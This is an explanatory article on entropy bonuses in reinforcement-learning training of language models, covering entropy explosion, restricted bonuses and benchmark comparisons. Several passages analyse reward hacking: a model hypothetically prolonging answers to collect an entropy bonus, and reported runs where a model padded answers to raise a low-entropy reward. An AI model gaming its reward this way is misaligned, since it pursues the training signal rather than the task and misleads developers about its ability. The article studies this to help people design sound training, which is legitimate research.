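These results may not apply to agents trained without existing data, because such data can guide exploration. The published pseudocode adds α log π to the target where SAC subtracts it, which would penalise entropy. This is presumably a misprint. For a new task, Ball and colleagues recommend starting without the entropy reward, then testing whether it helps.

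## Entropy bonuses in training language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics and programming, and some add an entropy bonus so that the model keeps trying different solutions. A language model controls when its answer ends, so in principle it could act like the agent in SimpleChain and keep writing because each extra word earns a bonus. As with robots, this depends on whether the return includes the entropy bonus.

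### An answer as an episode

The language model is the policy. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit, often several thousand tokens. For math problems, a program then typically checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

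The open model Qwen2.5-7B chooses among 152,064 tokens, so its entropy can reach log 152,064, or 11.9, at each step. Ordinary text is far more predictable, and entropy during this kind of training typically averages about 0.3 per token. The table shows how many extra tokens would raise the return as much as a correct answer if a developer added entropy to the return without discounting.

| Weight on entropy | Tokens of ordinary text (entropy 0.3) | Tokens chosen almost uniformly (entropy 11.9) |
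|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,300 | 84 |
| 0.005 | 670 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 67 | 2 |

At the lowest weight, 8,000 tokens of ordinary text would earn a bonus of 2.4, so a long answer with no solution would score higher than a short correct one. A model could score even higher by padding its answer and then giving the right result, because extra tokens carry no penalty.

Lowering the entropy bonus's weight might not help with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many developers use. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If all the answers were wrong, only their entropy bonuses would differ, and the division would magnify those differences however small the weight, as rescaling may have done in DoorKey.

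### Entropy as a cost at each token

Most methods avoid this incentive because they keep entropy out of the return. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, write the standard objective as

$$J = J_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{H}_t,$$

where T is the number of tokens in the answer, $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the entropy at token t and β is the weight. The advantages inside $J_{\text{task}}$ depend only on whether the answer is right. The program computes the gradient of each $\mathcal{H}_t$ with the preceding text held fixed, so no token gets credit for the entropy of later ones. This is an entropy cost. Dividing by T also means that a longer answer has no larger total bonus, although Jiang and colleagues attribute training failures partly to a bonus that accumulates with length.

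Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives what the gradient would be if the model maximised the total entropy of its answers:

$$\nabla\mathcal{H} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h}\nabla\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\sum_{t\ge h}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

The inner sum credits each token with its own improbability and that of every token after it. The end-of-text token has nothing after it, so this gradient would favour continuing the text over ending it. Shen's experiments compute entropy on text that an earlier copy of the model has already written and change only the probabilities at each position, so they don't use this gradient.

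*SCOPE-RL* (2025) splits the same gradient into a local term and a "trajectory-shift" term for a token's effect on what the model writes later. It focuses on the local term because, it argues, that term does most to prevent entropy from collapsing. The same distinction applies to penalties for diverging from a reference model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a penalty on the whole sequence penalizes each token for the divergence of all later tokens, while a token-level penalty counts only the token's own divergence. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) likewise warns that token-level losses leave out a token's influence on later tokens. With an entropy bonus, leaving out this influence removes the reward for stalling.

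An entropy bonus can still lengthen answers as a side effect, because it flattens the model's probabilities everywhere, including where the end-of-text token would otherwise be almost certain. In the extreme case of a uniform policy over 152,064 tokens, only about 5 per cent of answers would end before a limit of 8,192 tokens. A long answer from a high-entropy model is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to prolong its answers for a reward.

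### Spreading over the vocabulary

In the best-documented failure, the model instead becomes random and stops making sense. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, found that a bonus with a weight of 0.05 drove the policy to an almost uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues saw the same failure at a weight of only 0.005, when Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an "entropy explosion" at training step 40 and produced largely meaningless strings of tokens. A weight of 0.001 caused no explosion but did little to stop entropy from falling.

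Because the vocabulary is so large, a model can raise its entropy substantially by giving a little probability to nonsense tokens. Hu and colleagues found that typically fewer than five of Qwen2.5-7B's tokens have a probability above one in a million. A model that chooses evenly between two sensible words, which might be useful variety, has an entropy of 0.69 nats. It can reach the same entropy by giving one word a probability of 95.7 per cent and spreading the remaining 4.3 per cent evenly over the whole vocabulary.

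 The calculation ignores which words make sense, and so does the bonus.

The pressure towards nonsense also feeds on itself. In a softmax policy, the bonus pushes up a token's score in proportion to

$$\pi(a)\left(-\log\pi(a) - \mathcal{H}\right),$$

where π(a) is the token's probability. For a token with negligible probability the push is negligible too, but it grows as probability leaks out. This may be why entropy often stays steady for a while and then jumps. In one of Shen's runs it began to fluctuate wildly after about 175 steps.

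To test whether the improbable tokens were the cause, Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in three ways. The model solved 57.9 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, without a bonus, 53.2 per cent with a bonus over the full vocabulary, and 58.1 per cent with a bonus over only the most probable tokens. The comparison isolates the right factor, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the drop with the full-vocabulary bonus is about one and a half problems, and they did not repeat the training runs.

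### More room, more harm

In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) varied the permitted answer length while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. They trained it on MATH, a set of competition problems, and Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target.

Entropy bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved results at short token limits (512 for MATH and 32 for Countdown). At limits of 4,096 tokens and above, every weight tested gave worse MATH results than training without a bonus. In Countdown, a weight of 0.01 lowered the score by 30 percentage points at the 32-token limit and from 64.1% to zero at 512 tokens.

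Stalling is an unlikely explanation for this pattern. A longer limit would let a model collect more entropy, but Huang and colleagues apply entropy as a separate loss at each token, which gives the model no reason to prolong an answer. They attribute the harm to accumulated errors. If the model picks an invalid token with probability ε at each step, an answer of T tokens stays intact with probability (1 − ε)^T. With an error rate of one in 10,000, about 95 per cent of 512-token answers would stay intact, but only 44 per cent of 8,192-token answers would. The formula underestimates these shares where a model can notice and correct a slip, but it explains the direction of the results without assuming any incentive to delay.

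### Restricting the bonus

Most remedies confine the bonus to plausible tokens. Huang and colleagues compute entropy over either the two most probable tokens or the smallest set that holds 99 per cent of the probability. They also scale it up to match the full vocabulary, which multiplies the two-token version by about 17. This stronger bonus still helped, which suggests that the standard bonus does harm more because of which tokens it shifts probability to than because of its strength.

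Jiang and colleagues restrict the bonus to probable tokens and to the most uncertain positions in each answer. They also penalise departures from the initial entropy instead of maximising entropy. Without this penalty, entropy rose too far even at a weight of 0.0001, and the average score fell from 46.1 to 30.6. One possible reason is that their set of probable tokens grows as the policy flattens, so the restriction weakens as entropy rises.

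Shen's method, AEnt, excludes the least probable quarter or third of the vocabulary and adjusts the entropy bonus's weight during training, lowering it when entropy exceeds an upper limit and raising it when entropy drops below a lower one. From a vocabulary of 150,000, the exclusion would still leave at least 100,000 tokens, so the adjustable weight may matter more for stability. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) also holds entropy near a target, 0.55. Its developers had found that high entropy accompanied answers that mixed languages, and the mixing stopped once they controlled entropy.

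The table compares scores, in per cent, without a bonus, with the standard bonus and with each paper's restricted version.

| Study and test | No bonus | Standard bonus | Restricted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average of six tests | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Shen, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, same tests | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of five tests | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
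| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 |

At weights low enough to avoid an explosion, the standard bonus changes scores by less than one point. The restricted versions do better by only one to three points, and researchers tested each version on their own behalf as its developers. Shen explains the weak results with a bound on how much reward an entropy-maximising model can lose. But at a weight of 0.002 and a limit of 3,072 tokens, the bound is about 73, while the most a model can lose is 1. The bound also applies to total entropy, which the experiments did not maximise. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that developers have obtained strong results both with and without entropy bonuses.

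Other methods seek variety without an entropy bonus. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) regulates entropy by modifying the advantages or PPO's clipping limits. Hu and colleagues add a random number from 1 to 10 to half of the prompts. They reward the model for being confident once it has seen the number, so that different numbers lead to different solutions without making each word more random.

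### An entropy term that lengthened answers

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, set out to encourage longer reasoning. They add a term to each token's advantage $A_t$:

$$\psi_t = \min\left(\alpha\,\mathcal{H}_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\right),$$

with κ = 2, and α = 0.4 for GRPO or 0.1 for PPO. The program treats the entropy $\mathcal{H}_t$ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, so the term does not directly push entropy up. The clip limits the addition to half the size of the advantage, so a token in a wrong answer can never end up with a positive one.

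Although this term is part of the advantage, it doesn't reward delay, because it depends on the entropy at the token's own position. That entropy is the same whichever token the model draws, so the term leaves the expected gradient unchanged where the clip has no effect. Its systematic effect comes from the clip. With α = 0.4 and an entropy above 1.25, an advantage of +1 becomes +1.5 and an advantage of −1 becomes −0.5, so the model learns three times as strongly from success as from failure at uncertain points.

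Answers became much longer, but several findings suggest that the model was not lengthening them to collect entropy. After 2,000 steps its average entropy was 0.17, against 0.34 under ordinary GRPO, so it would have needed answers twice as long to accumulate the same total. Repetition stayed about the same. With GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on a 500-problem version of MATH rose from 55.3 to 58.5 per cent. A run with a standard entropy bonus had higher entropy but shorter answers than the run with the new term.

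At least some of the extra length looks like useful reasoning. In one example, the model trained without the method gave a wrong answer in 725 tokens, while the model trained with it worked through several cases and found the right answer in 3,023. But Cheng and colleagues chose that example, and they measured reflection by counting words such as "verify" and "check", which a model can write without checking anything. The gain may also depend on the setting. When Jiang and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model averaged 43.5 per cent, slightly below the 44.2 per cent it averaged when trained without the method. Limiting both models to the same number of tokens would show how much of the improvement depends on length.

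### Rewards for low entropy

Some researchers reward low entropy instead of high entropy, to train models without correct answers to check against. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a reward equal to minus the average entropy per token, which is higher when the model is more certain, in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* In their main results, answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer within 100 steps.

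An appendix reports the reverse for some runs. With 16 sampled answers per question, answers grew to about 8,100 tokens, almost the limit, while entropy fell close to zero and accuracy fell from a peak of 16.6 per cent to 13.9 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, which used the same number of samples. Still, rewarding low average entropy encourages such padding. If 1,000 tokens of real work have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 7,000 fully predictable tokens lowers the average to 0.06. The model would then be padding its answers to increase a reward for certainty, the opposite of exploiting an entropy bonus.

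*Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses the negative sum of the token entropies as the reward, instead of their negative average. Padding can't increase this reward, and every uncertain token lowers it, so it favours short answers.

### Has a language model stalled for entropy?

There is no clear documented case of a language model prolonging its answers to collect an entropy bonus. The closest is a run in which Shen kept the weight on entropy constant. Entropy rose sharply, and the answers grew longer and repeated the same patterns of reasoning without scoring any better. This resembles the walker's splits, but Shen's bonus was a loss term at each token. Shen suggests a simpler explanation, that answers grow longer under entropy bonuses because a less certain model tends to keep writing.

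*GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) is a more ambiguous case because it uses entropy to shape the reward itself. It reports that entropy recovered after an initial dip and that answers lengthened with it, and interprets this as more thorough reasoning. The lengthening alone can't show whether that is right. *PEAR* (2025) found that average entropy and answer length rise together across many reasoning models. Length can also grow without an entropy bonus. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model with PPO on problems it never solved, so every answer received a reward of −0.5. PPO averages its loss over the tokens of an answer, so the same penalty weighs less per token in a longer answer, and the loss fell as answers lengthened.

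A direct test would be to train one model with the summed entropy of each answer added to its reward, and another with the same entropy applied only as a loss term at each token. If the first model wrote longer answers than the second with the same entropy per token, but solved no more problems, it would be stalling as the agent does in SimpleChain.
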